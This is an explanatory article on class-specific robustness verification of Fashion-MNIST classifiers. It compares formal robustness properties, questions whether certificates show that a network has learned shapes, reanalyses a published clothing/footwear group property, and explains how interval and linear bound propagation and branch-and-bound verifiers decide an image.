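# Class-specific robustness verification as a test of what an image classifier has learned

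## What the test checks and why people read concepts into it

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Such a network can label nearly every image in a test set correctly and still change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice. A robustness verifier tries to prove that no such alteration exists for a given image. Class-specific robustness verification means running the verifier on images of each class and reporting how many it proves safe in each, such as how many ankle boots and how many shirts. Some people treat these results as a sign of what the network has learned. If nearly all the boots pass and few of the shirts do, they conclude that the network has learned the shape of a boot but not that of a shirt.

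### One boot and its ten scores

Fashion-MNIST is a convenient dataset for trying this. It has 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 7,000 in each of ten classes. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, built it from the catalogue of the online retailer Zalando. Six classes are clothing (T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, shirt), three are footwear (sandal, sneaker, ankle boot), and the last is bag. The way the dataset was made gives some reason to expect outlines to matter. The labels come from Zalando's "silhouette code" for each product, which its fashion experts assign by hand. Xiao and colleagues also left out white products, which barely show against the background, and sharpened the images most strongly near the outlines.

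TensorFlow's *Basic classification*, a beginner's guide to a widely used software library, trains a small network on these images. The network takes the 784 pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, passes them through a layer of 128 neurons and outputs ten raw scores, called logits, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest logit and gets 88.6% of the test images right.

The first test image is an ankle boot. The guide turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. The gap between two logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and the published probabilities give these gaps:

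| Class | Group | Probability | Logit gap below ankle boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | footwear | 98.68% | 0 |
| Sneaker | footwear | 1.16% | 4.4 |
| Sandal | footwear | 0.16% | 6.4 |
| T-shirt/top | clothing | 0.0007% | 11.9 |
| Shirt | clothing | 0.0003% | 12.6 |
| Coat | clothing | 0.00009% | 13.9 |
| Bag | bag | 0.00005% | 14.5 |
| Trouser | clothing | 0.000009% | 16.2 |
| Pullover | clothing | 0.000002% | 17.6 |
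| Dress | clothing | 0.000002% | 17.9 |

The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, so this boot has a margin of 4.4, with sneaker as the runner-up. The seven classes that are not footwear together receive about twelve millionths of the probability. A reader could easily conclude from this one row of numbers that the network has learned to recognize footwear.

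The margin describes one image, but a verifier checks a whole neighbourhood of images. Call the boot image x. Its ε-ball in the L∞ norm is the set of all images x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i. A certificate is a proof that a stated property of the output holds for every image in the ball. Here the property is that the ankle-boot logit stays above the other nine, so the margin stays positive. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call this classification robustness and compare it with several stricter and looser definitions.

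Nobody could establish robustness by testing every image within distance ε of the original one at a time. Vehicle is a language for writing properties that verifiers check, and its tutorial chapter *Proving Neural Network Robustness* uses ε = 0.005 in its example. At that radius, a pixel with 256 possible grey levels can move up or down by at most one level. For a 784-pixel image, that still allows up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits.

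Small changes to many pixels can add up to overcome a margin of 4.4. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear score, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. Shifting each of n pixels by ε in the most damaging direction moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, weights averaging only 0.057 are enough to move a score by 4.4, provided every pixel has room to move. Networks with hidden layers are not linear, but they are fragile too. Casadio and colleagues trained a network of about the same size as the TensorFlow one on Fashion-MNIST in the ordinary way, and their verifier could prove classification robustness for 1.5% of the images.

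### From a flipped label to a missing concept

The Vehicle chapter uses this kind of fragility to question the common view that a network with high accuracy on MNIST, the older set of handwritten digits that Fashion-MNIST imitates, has learnt what a handwritten digit is. It shows an image that a network confidently labels 0. After a faint perturbation, the network confidently labels the image 5, although any person still sees a 0. The chapter explains that people implicitly assume that similar-looking images belong to the same class. Test-set accuracy does not check whether a network follows this assumption, and ε-ball robustness is the simplest way to state it formally.

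Goodfellow and his co-authors had put the point more harshly. They wrote that classifiers that do well on test data are "not learning the true underlying concepts" and have built a Potemkin village. The argument is the same in both versions. Anything that has the concept of a 0 keeps the label when the image changes invisibly. This network does not keep the label, so it lacks the concept. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to resist it has to dispute the first premise.

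In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function from images to numbers. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation. Some features are useful but not robust. To show that networks rely on such features, they took training images, perturbed each one slightly until a standard network assigned it another class, and relabelled it with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on it did well on the original test images.

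So a fragile network may have learned something real about the data that people cannot see, and it may also have learned the shape. In the scheme that Ilyas and colleagues use, a classifier adds up many weighted features, and the sum can include a feature for the outline even when many brittle features outweigh it. A low number of certificates for a class is therefore poor evidence that the network has not learned the shape of that class.

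### The argument run backwards

The class-specific test turns the tutorial's argument around. Written out for ankle boots, it needs three premises:

1. A network that recognises ankle boots by their shape keeps the label under small pixel changes, because small changes leave the shape alone.
2. The verifier proves that the label holds throughout the ε-balls of most ankle boots.
3. A network that recognised ankle boots in some other way would not pass.

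From these it follows that the network recognises ankle boots by their shape. People who use the test informally tend to leave out the claim that other networks would fail, and without it the argument is a textbook fallacy, affirming the consequent. (If it has rained the street is wet; the street is wet; but someone may have washed a car.)

The claim is also false as a general statement. A network that answers "ankle boot" for every image gets a certificate for every ankle boot, at any ε, yet it has learned nothing. Overall accuracy would expose that network, but the problem also arises with less trivial classifiers. Suppose a classifier separates bags from sandals by average brightness and answers "bag" above 0.4. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the average can't change by more than ε either, so a bag with an average of 0.6 gets a certificate for every ε below 0.2. Shuffling that bag's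 pixels into noise leaves the average unchanged, so the classifier still answers "bag".

Trained networks can resemble these toy examples. *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* (2018) describes a network designed to resist attack and generates the inputs that most strongly activate each class output. The inputs for sneakers had no comprehensible features, and the paper concludes that the class had come to mean "none of the above". The paper tested robustness with attacks, not certificates, but a class that the network chooses by default could pass a per-class check even if the network had learned no shape for it. In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026), changing the brightness of Fashion-MNIST images by adding a constant to every pixel drastically improved the classification of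 bags. The paper attributes this to the handle becoming clearer, which is an explanation based on shape, but a network that had simply associated bags with bright images would show the same improvement.

What remains is evidence, and its strength depends on how often networks without the concept would pass. Let S stand for "the network recognises boots by shape" and R for "boots have high robust recall", where robust recall is the share of a class's images that the network classifies correctly throughout their ε-balls. Then

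odds(S given R) = odds(S) × P(R given S) / P(R given not S).

Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten networks that use shape would reach high robust recall, and so would six in ten of those that don't. A good result would then multiply the odds that a network uses shape by only 1.5. If just one in ten of the others would pass, it would multiply those odds by nine. Most of the work in making the test informative is finding out how often networks that don't use shape would pass.

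### Why the backwards reading is attractive anyway

Inferring what a classifier has learned from its robustness is valid in some settings, which probably explains much of the appeal. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task with one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones, each correlated with the label by a tiny amount η. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy. An adversary who can shift every feature by 2η reverses those correlations, and accuracy drops below 1%. Training against that adversary produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. In this task, a classifier that accurate under attack must be using the strong feature, because only that feature remains reliable. The inference is weaker for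 Fashion-MNIST, where an item's outline may survive perturbations within an ε-ball, but so may average brightness and the amount of the frame the item fills.

Tsipras and colleagues also argued that robust training builds in invariances that people have, and should therefore bring networks closer to human vision. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) took up this idea, describing robust training as imposing a "human prior" on the features a model can learn. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) comes closest to a class-by-class reading. It extracted a pattern for each class from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The patterns showed clear, simplified object shapes when the network had undergone adversarial training, which means training on worst-case perturbed images found by an attack.

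These findings make the backwards reading a reasonable hypothesis, but they are only indirect evidence for it. They compare whole networks with each other, whereas the class-specific test compares boots with shirts within one network. The evidence is also mostly pictures, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out about claims that robust vision models are human-aligned. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) cites work in which even robust models make errors unlike people's.

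### An informal practice without a name

Nobody seems to have published the inference itself for footwear or bags, and it has no established name. It is best regarded as an informal practice that combines per-class verification with research on which features networks rely on.

Published work on per-class robustness has other purposes, such as fairness and security. Bosman and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness is distributed within each class of MNIST and found significant differences between classes in most cases. They were concerned with fairness, because a network that is more robust on some classes than others may treat people unequally. AIhub's *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (2023) explains that a spam filter needs certificates only for the spam class, because spammers try to get spam classified as legitimate mail and nobody attacks in the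 other direction. The research paper behind that article, *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023), includes a test on distinguishing Fashion-MNIST shirts from T-shirts.

The closest thing to a footwear test is in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026). They checked a group property, which concerns a set of classes instead of a single class. For an image of footwear, the true class's logit has to exceed the logits of five clothing classes throughout the ε-ball. For an image of clothing, it has to exceed those of the footwear classes. Trouser and bag belong to neither group. At ε = 0.1, the verifier proved the property for 19% of the sampled test images with an ordinarily trained network. When the training objective included the property, the figure rose to 87% in the results table,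 though the introduction gives 97%. Flinkow and colleagues draw no conclusion about learned shapes. The increase is a reason to hesitate before drawing one, because the network was trained directly for the property and could satisfy it using any features that worked.

### Three things "learned the concept" can mean

One problem is that "the network has learned what a boot looks like" can mean at least three things, and a certificate is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

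The most modest claim is that the network labels boots correctly. A certificate addresses this directly, but only for the images in one ball, and it assumes that every image in the ball deserves that label. Casadio and colleagues note that this assumption can fail for ambiguous images, which a small change ought to move into another class. Two photographs of different boots will also nearly always differ by more than 0.1 at some pixel, which puts each outside the other's ball, so a proof about one does not extend to the other. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers typically want to know about all the relevant balls rather than a single one. Reporting by class partly meets this need by pooling many balls, but the pool covers only the neighbourhoods of the images someone chose to verify.

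A stronger claim is that the decision depends on shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines shape as non-repeating geometric structure, including both the overall silhouette and distinctive local parts. A label depends on shape if it would change when that structure changed and other things, such as brightness, stayed the same. A small ε-ball contains no such change. Every image in it shows the same boot in slightly different greys, which is why the average-brightness classifier could pass.

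The strongest claim is that some neuron, or some pattern across neurons, represents the shape of a boot. This can be true even if the output doesn't depend on shape, because a network may encode an outline in a hidden layer without using it in the output. It can also be false when the output does depend on shape, because a network may respond to outlines by matching pixels against a rough template, with no part that one could sensibly label "boot shape". The certificates discussed here constrain only the relation between input and output, so two networks that compute the same function from pixels to logits have exactly the same certificates, however different their hidden layers.

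## Turning a claim about a concept into a property to verify

A verifier checks statements about pixel values and output numbers. No pixel or logit represents shape, so anyone testing the claim "the network has learned the shape of an ankle boot" has to replace it with a formula, and much of the result depends on the formula they choose. Fashion-MNIST networks have passed on nearly every image under one formula and on almost none under another that sounds similar.

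### Four formulas for "robust"

Here, c is the true class of an image x, z_j(x) is the logit of class j, and p_j(x) is its softmax probability. Casadio and colleagues compare four properties, each of which must hold for every image x′ in the ε-ball around x.

| Property | Requirement on every x′ | Extra parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | z_c(x′) > z_j(x′) for every other class j | none |
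| Strong classification robustness | p_c(x′) ≥ η | η, a minimum score |
| Standard robustness | ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ ≤ δ | δ, the largest allowed change in output |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ | L, the largest allowed rate of change |

The formulas for standard and Lipschitz robustness do not contain the class c. A network that gives the same ten logits to every image satisfies both for every class, so neither property by itself can support a claim about a particular class.

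Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. Inside the ball, ‖x′ − x‖ is at most ε, so a Lipschitz constant of L keeps the output within εL of its value at x, which is standard robustness with δ = εL. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the output to change by the full δ after a tiny step, and the Lipschitz bound does not.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and the threshold η is above 0.5, because no other class can then score higher than the true class. With η = 0.4, the true class could have 0.41 while another class has 0.5. The implication also fails on raw logits, since an image of a boot can have a boot logit of 0.6 and a sneaker logit of 6. Flinkow and colleagues apply the threshold to logits and therefore call plain classification robustness the stronger of the two. Strictly, neither implies the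 other on logits, because the true class can have the highest logit even when that logit is negative. In their results, the logit threshold was much easier to satisfy. Networks trained to keep the true logit above 0.6 provably did so for 99.0% of the Fashion-MNIST images checked, while networks trained with the same method for classification robustness provably achieved it for 23.2%. Interpreting a result for "strong" robustness therefore requires knowing the output scale.

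Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a blurry 7 that a network recognises with 51% confidence. A perturbation that raises the confidence to 91% changes the output a lot but leaves the label the same, while one that lowers it to 49% barely changes the output but changes the label to 9. Standard robustness does guarantee the label when the margin is large enough. If no logit can change by more than δ, the gap between two logits shrinks by at most 2δ, so any correctly labelled image with a margin above 2δ keeps its label. The TensorFlow boot has a margin of 4.4, so its label is guaranteed if δ is below 2.2.

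### From 3 images to 68

Casadio and colleagues trained four small networks on Fashion-MNIST, each with 30 hidden neurons. One was trained normally, and each of the other three was trained with an added penalty for violating one property, either strong classification robustness (η = 0.52), standard robustness (δ = 10) or Lipschitz robustness (L = 10). They then used Marabou, a neural network verifier, to check the properties on 200 test images at ε = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images for which Marabou proved each property.

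| Property verified | Ordinary training | Strong classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Standard robustness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With training for standard robustness, Marabou proved that property for about two thirds of the images but classification robustness for only 2%. This gap is unsurprising because, under the margin rule, δ = 10 protects a label only when the margin exceeds 20. Training for strong classification robustness barely helped either, possibly because a threshold of 0.52 protects no label on the scale of the verified networks' outputs. These were raw scores clamped between −100 and 100, since Marabou could not handle softmax.

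The top right figure matters most for the concept question. Lipschitz training raised classification robustness from 3 images to 68, which Casadio and colleagues remark that their theory does not predict. The added penalty only encourages the output to change slowly, without reference to any class or outline. Accuracy hardly changed (from 88.2% to 86.6% in versions of the networks with 100 hidden neurons). If certificates counted as learned shapes, the second network would have learned the shapes of more than twenty times as many items. Slowly changing networks may rely more on outlines, but the certificates would look the same if the networks relied on average brightness.

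A robustness property is also incomplete without a value for ε, the perturbation radius. *Property-Driven Training*, a chapter of the Vehicle tutorial, verifies a simple Fashion-MNIST model on 500 images at four increasing radii. The number of images proved robust falls from 413 to 149, then 19, then 0.

The formula also depends on which label the network's prediction on x′ is compared with. Many definitions use the network's own prediction on x instead of the true label, so an ankle boot that the network classifies as a sneaker everywhere in the ball counts as robust. Casadio and colleagues prefer this comparison during training, so that a penalty for fragility does not also penalize error. But a claim about what the network has learned about boots should count the error, so robust recall uses the true label.

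### Adding confidence

Classification robustness treats a label held at 99% and one held at 22% as the same. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, define variants that don't:

- Relaxed robustness tolerates a changed label if the network's confidence in the new label is below a threshold τ.
- Strong robustness applies to images that the network labels with confidence of at least τ₁, and requires the label to survive with confidence above τ₂.
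- Smoothness requires the confidence in the original label to change by less than τ.

One example is a photograph that a network labels "horse" with 85.64% confidence. A perturbation of 16/255 changes the label to "deer", but with only 24.13% confidence, and "horse" is close behind at 20.42%. The photograph fails ordinary robustness because its label changes, but it passes the relaxed kind because no image in the ball gets a wrong label with 80% confidence or more. A photograph of a ship has the opposite problem, since it keeps its label under perturbation while the confidence drops from 96.17% to 22.21%. The ship is more worrying for the question of whether the network has learned the concept, because many images of a class could be certified this way even if the network barely recognizes the class.

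Verifiers mostly handle linear comparisons, and softmax contains exponentials, so Afzal and colleagues replace each confidence threshold with a gap between the top two logits. With ten classes and a threshold of 80%, a lead below ln 4 ≈ 1.39 guarantees less than 80% confidence, and a lead above ln 36 ≈ 3.58 guarantees more. Between those values, whether confidence reaches 80% depends on the other eight logits. The TensorFlow boot's lead of 4.4 is above the upper bound. The approximation produces some false alarms, since a relaxed check at 80% can return a counterexample whose real confidence is as low as 30.8%.

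### Permitting some confusions

If the claim is that a classifier has learned footwear, rather than boots specifically, it should not fail because the prediction changes from boot to sneaker. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) defines affinity robustness for such cases. The definition requires a list of affinity sets, which are sets of classes that the network is allowed to confuse with each other. Let Fᵏ(x) be the k classes with the highest logits. The network is affinity-robust at x if, for some k, Fᵏ(x′) is the same set for every x′ in the ball around x and is contained in one affinity set.

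With {sandal, sneaker, ankle boot} as an affinity set, an image of a boot passes if "ankle boot" ranks first throughout the ball, if boot and sneaker remain the top two in either order, or if the three footwear classes remain the top three in any order. This is a little stricter than requiring the label to stay within footwear. If the classifier ranks boot, shirt, sneaker for one image in the ball and sneaker, shirt, boot for another, both labels are footwear, but the boot fails because no fixed set of top classes fits inside the footwear set.

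Leino and Fredrikson tried this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Permitting confusion within a superclass raised the share of images that were both correct and certified from 28.1% to 32.3%. They also trained a network that could leave up to five top classes unseparated, without specifying which classes belonged together. For 78% of the images it could certify, the resulting set lay inside a single superclass. This is more interesting than a plain certificate, although a set with only one class fits trivially. Some of the sets that crossed superclasses seem to reflect shared colour or background more than shared shape, such as tulip, sweet pepper and poppy, or shark and sea.

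The verdict also depends on who writes the list. For handwritten digits, Afzal and colleagues use affinity sets that group 7 with 1 and 9, but 4 only with 8. A perturbation that changes the classifier's output from 7 to 9 is therefore acceptable, but one that changes it from 4 to 9 is a failure.

### The Clothing/Footwear formula

The group property of Flinkow and colleagues takes another route and keeps the true class in the formula. Let C be the clothing classes without trouser, and F the three footwear classes. For every x′ in the ball:

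- if c is in F, then z_c(x′) ≥ z_i(x′) for every i in C;
- if c is in C, then z_c(x′) ≥ z_i(x′) for every i in F.

They use the same formula for training and verification. Each comparison becomes a number, z_i − z_c, which is positive when the comparison fails. Their system, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), merges these numbers into one penalty with a soft maximum, (1/p) ln Σ exp(p(z_i − z_c)). As p grows, the soft maximum approaches the worst violation. At each training step, an attack searches the ball for the image with the highest penalty, and the optimiser reduces that penalty along with the ordinary classification loss. They weight the two terms so that the penalty's gradient is half the size of the classification loss's gradient.

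For comparison, they also trained networks with penalties from two earlier systems. DL2 adds up the violations, so its penalty is zero once every comparison holds. The other penalty comes from Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for describing how signals behave over time, and smooths the maximum differently. They then ran Marabou on a fixed random sample of the test set at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The figures are means over five training runs, with standard deviations for the verified rate.

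| Training | Accuracy (%) | Verified (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DL2 | 86.9 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 |
| STL, best setting | 87.0 | 28.4 ± 16.0 | 34.4 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 2.0 |
| QLL, p = 2 | 84.9 | 90.4 ± 12.6 | 8.2 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 |
| QLL, p = 10 | 85.3 | 88.0 ± 11.4 | 10.4 |

These rows show where the paper's two headline figures come from, and neither is a mistake. The 97.4% in the introduction is the result for p = 1, the best of four settings, while the main results table includes only p = 5, which gives 87.2%. Results for all four settings are in the appendix.

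A plausible reason p = 1 comes out ahead is that a low p builds in a safety margin, which verification requires. If the true class leads all five clothing classes by the same amount m, the soft maximum equals (ln 5)/p − m. The penalty then drops below zero only when the lead exceeds 1.61 logits at p = 1, against 0.16 at p = 10. Flinkow and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the order of the settings could partly be luck, since results spread by around 12 points over five runs.

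The DL2 row also shows why a proof is useful. An attack built from DL2's own penalty found no violation on 99.8% of the test images, but with an attack built from QLL's penalty, that figure fell to 61.8%. The verifier could prove the property for only 31.0% of its sample.

### Where the formula and the word "footwear" part company

An image can be verified even if the network does not always recognize it as footwear, and it can fail verification even if the network always does. Two sets of logits for a picture of a sneaker show both cases.

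In one case, the true class is sneaker, and the logits are 1 for sneaker, 5 for sandal, 2 for shirt and lower for every other class. The network predicts sandal, which is also footwear. The formula still fails because it requires the true class to score higher than the clothing classes, and sneaker scores lower than shirt.

In the other, bag has a logit of 9, sneaker has 3, shirt has 2, and all other clothing classes are below 3. The formula holds because sneaker has a higher logit than every clothing class, even though the network classifies the image as a bag.

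| Requirement | Sandal 5, shirt 2, sneaker 1 | Bag 9, sneaker 3, shirt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The label is sneaker | fails | fails |
| Clothing/Footwear formula | fails | holds |
| The label is some kind of footwear | holds | fails |

Since logits change continuously with the pixels and none of these comparisons is a tie, the results are the same throughout a small enough ball. A verifier could therefore certify the second image even though the network classifies every point in the ball as a bag. Another problem is that the formula uses ≥, so a network that gave all ten classes equal scores would satisfy it on every image. The accuracy figures rule that out here, but a strict inequality would remove the problem.

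Footwear can be written as a formula requiring the highest logit among the three footwear classes to exceed the highest among the other seven, which include bag and trouser. To check it, a verifier can take the other seven classes one at a time and search the ball for an image where that class scores at least as high as all three footwear classes. If the verifier proves that no such image exists for any of the seven, the label is footwear everywhere in the ball. Alternatively, Afzal and colleagues' method handles combinations of "and" and "or" by adding a few layers to the network, so that the verifier only has to compare one output with a constant.

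*A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025) uses another group property, for traffic signs. The summed probability of each group, such as speed limits or danger signs, must be either at most δ or at least 1 − δ. This formula leaves out the true class, so a boot that the network confidently takes for clothing would pass. The property becomes useful once someone checks that the network puts the original image in the right group. For δ below one half, the sum cannot move from the high range to the low range without crossing the forbidden values between them, so a group that starts high stays high throughout the ball. For a group of three classes, δ below 0.25 also ensures that the top label belongs to the group.

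### Trousers and bags pass for free

A larger problem with the Clothing/Footwear formula is that neither C nor F includes trouser or bag, although Flinkow and colleagues describe the two sets as a partition of the labels. Both clauses begin with "if", and an image of trousers or a bag meets neither condition. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so every such image satisfies the property, whatever the network outputs.

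These classes make up 20% of the Fashion-MNIST test set. The ordinarily trained networks have a verified rate of 19.0%, with a standard deviation of zero over five training runs. If the rate measured something the networks had learned, it should vary between runs, as it does at half the radius, where it is 54.0 ± 11.0%. The lack of variation at the full radius suggests that the 19.0% rate doesn't depend on what the networks learned.

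The sample size can be guessed as well. All the verified rates for this property are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which is what an average of five runs on 100 images would produce. A random hundred would contain 20 trousers and bags on average, give or take 4, so 19 would be perfectly ordinary. On this reading the ordinarily trained networks earned no certificates at all for clothing or footwear. If 19 images passed automatically in every run, the rates on the remaining 81 would be:

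| Training | Reported rate (%) | Rate without automatic passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.0 | 0 |
| DL2 | 31.0 | 15 |
| STL, best setting | 28.4 | 12 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 87.2 | 84 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 97.4 | 97 |

This remains an inference. The paper's appendix gives the formula and describes the sample as random and fixed, but does not break it down by class. The documentation of the accompanying software, PyPI's *Property-Driven Machine Learning*, lists a general group constraint but none for clothing and footwear. A breakdown of the verified images by true class would settle the matter, because if the inference is correct, 100% of trouser and bag images should be verified under every training method. The correction would not change the ranking of the methods, but it would change the conclusion about ordinary training from "a fifth of the images are provably safe from confusion between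 clothing and footwear" to "none are".

### Choosing between class, pair and group

Classification robustness for a boot requires nine pair properties to hold together: boot scores higher than sneaker throughout the ball, boot scores higher than sandal, and so on through the other classes. The Clothing/Footwear formula combines five of the nine pair properties for a boot, and three of the nine for a shirt. If the results of all nine pair queries are stored for each image, they therefore give both the class result and the Clothing/Footwear result without another verifier run. The corrected footwear property can't be split this way because it allows any of the three footwear classes to have the winning score, so it needs its own query.

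Running all nine queries takes time, so it is tempting to check fewer classes. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025), whose experiments include Fashion-MNIST, uses Marabou to check only the class with the second-highest score on the original image. For the TensorFlow boot, that would mean checking sneaker, which is 4.4 logits behind, and ignoring sandal, which is 6.4 behind. The runner-up is usually the class most likely to overtake, but this isn't guaranteed, so a report should present such a certificate as a result about those two classes rather than as classification robustness.

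Pair properties are often the most informative choice for a claim about shape. An ankle boot differs from a pair of trousers in outline, brightness and how much of the frame it fills, and a network could use any of these to tell them apart. A boot and a sneaker have more in common, and an obvious difference is the shaft around the ankle. A proof that the network never confuses boots and sneakers within the ball does not show that it uses the shaft, but it leaves fewer other explanations.

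The class property suits the broader claim that the network can tell boots from everything else in the dataset. It is also the hardest to satisfy, and a failure does not show which other class caused it. If 30% of boots pass, the rest may all have failed against sneakers, which would be weak evidence that the network has not learned what footwear looks like.

Testing that last claim requires a group property, with every class either inside or outside the group. An image that passes the class property always passes the corrected footwear property at the same ε, so the group rate is always at least as high as the class rate for the same images. Comparing a group rate for footwear with a class rate for shirts would therefore be meaningless. Images from outside the group also need checking, with the two sides swapped, to catch a network that labels every image "sneaker".

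Researchers should write down their chosen property before seeing any results, because Fashion-MNIST has 90 ordered pairs of classes and many possible groups of classes, and some will look impressive by chance. They should also test a network not trained on that property, since rates as high as QLL's may reflect only the training.

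## How a verifier decides a single image

Once the property is a formula, a verifier checks it for one image at a time. For classification robustness, this means determining whether the margin stays positive everywhere in the ε-ball. Finding the exact minimum of the margin can take a very long time, so most verifiers first compute a lower bound, a number that the margin provably never falls below. If the lower bound is positive, the verifier certifies the image. If it is negative, the true minimum may still be positive, so the verifier has to tighten the bound, find a counterexample or give up.

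A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. The neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

The "image" has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and ε is 0.1.

### Passing ranges through the network

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range and works forward from the pixels:

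1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁.
3. h₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
4. The smallest margin these ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.3 = −0.2.

The bound is negative, so the answer is "unknown", even though the margin is 0.2 everywhere in the ball. Both neurons stay positive there, so ReLU leaves their values unchanged, and the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.2.

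Step 4 introduces the error by combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. The lowest h₁ needs a pixel sum of 0.8 and the highest h₂ needs a sum of 1.2, so no image can produce both. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this the dependency problem and notes that it can make interval arithmetic greatly overestimate the range of a complex function.

Intervals work if the ball is small enough. For this network, their lower bound is 0.2 − 4ε. At ε = 0.04 the bound is 0.04, which is positive, so the verifier certifies the image.

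### Keeping the link between neurons

Linear bound propagation keeps a formula for each neuron instead of only a range. CROWN and DeepPoly are two names for the best-known version. If a neuron's input z cannot change sign within the ball, the formula is exact. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU has a bend in that range, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

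αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The verifier then works backward from the margin, substituting these lines layer by layer until only pixels remain. It uses the lower line for neurons that raise the margin and the upper line for neurons that reduce it. The result is a bound of the form margin ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b. The smallest value of the right-hand side in the ball is its value at the original image minus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

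In the example at ε = 0.1, both neurons stay positive, the pixels cancel out and the bound is exactly 0.2. Above ε = 0.25, the input to h₂ can become negative and the bend matters:

| ε | True minimum margin | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −0.1 |

At ε = 0.4 the property is false, since the image (0.2, 0) is in the ball and has a margin of −0.1. Intervals can prove the property only for ε below 0.05, whereas linear bounds prove it up to 0.35, where it stops holding. A search for this image's critical ε would therefore give a value seven times smaller with intervals than with linear bounds, for the same network.

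### Splitting a neuron into two cases

Linear bounds can be looser than this, for example when h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) replaces h₂ and the margin is h₃ − 0.5h₁ + 0.55. For the same image and ε = 0.1, the input to h₃ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. A lower line with slope 0 or 1 gives a bound of −0.05, but the true minimum is 0.05.

Branch-and-bound deals with this by splitting the ball into two cases, according to the sign of the input to h₃:

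- If x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, then h₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The margin is 0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.45, which is at least 0.05.
- If x₁ + x₂ is below 1, then h₃ = 0. The margin is 0.55 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂), which is above 0.05.

Every image in the ball belongs to one of the two cases, so the property holds. The verifier has to use the condition that defines each case. If it computed the first formula's minimum over the whole ball, where the sum can be as low as 0.8, it would get −0.05 again.

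When a case stays undecided, the verifier splits it on another neuron. Once it has fixed the sign of every neuron's input, the network is linear within that case, and the verifier can calculate the minimum exactly. A verifier is complete if it continues until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

A better slope can sometimes make a split unnecessary. With α = 0.5, the linear bound for the example is 0.05. The α-CROWN method searches for such slopes by gradient ascent, but in larger networks even the best slopes can leave a gap. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore combines optimised slopes with branch-and-bound. Its developers explain in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, that the β in the name refers to the technique that builds each case's condition into the bound.

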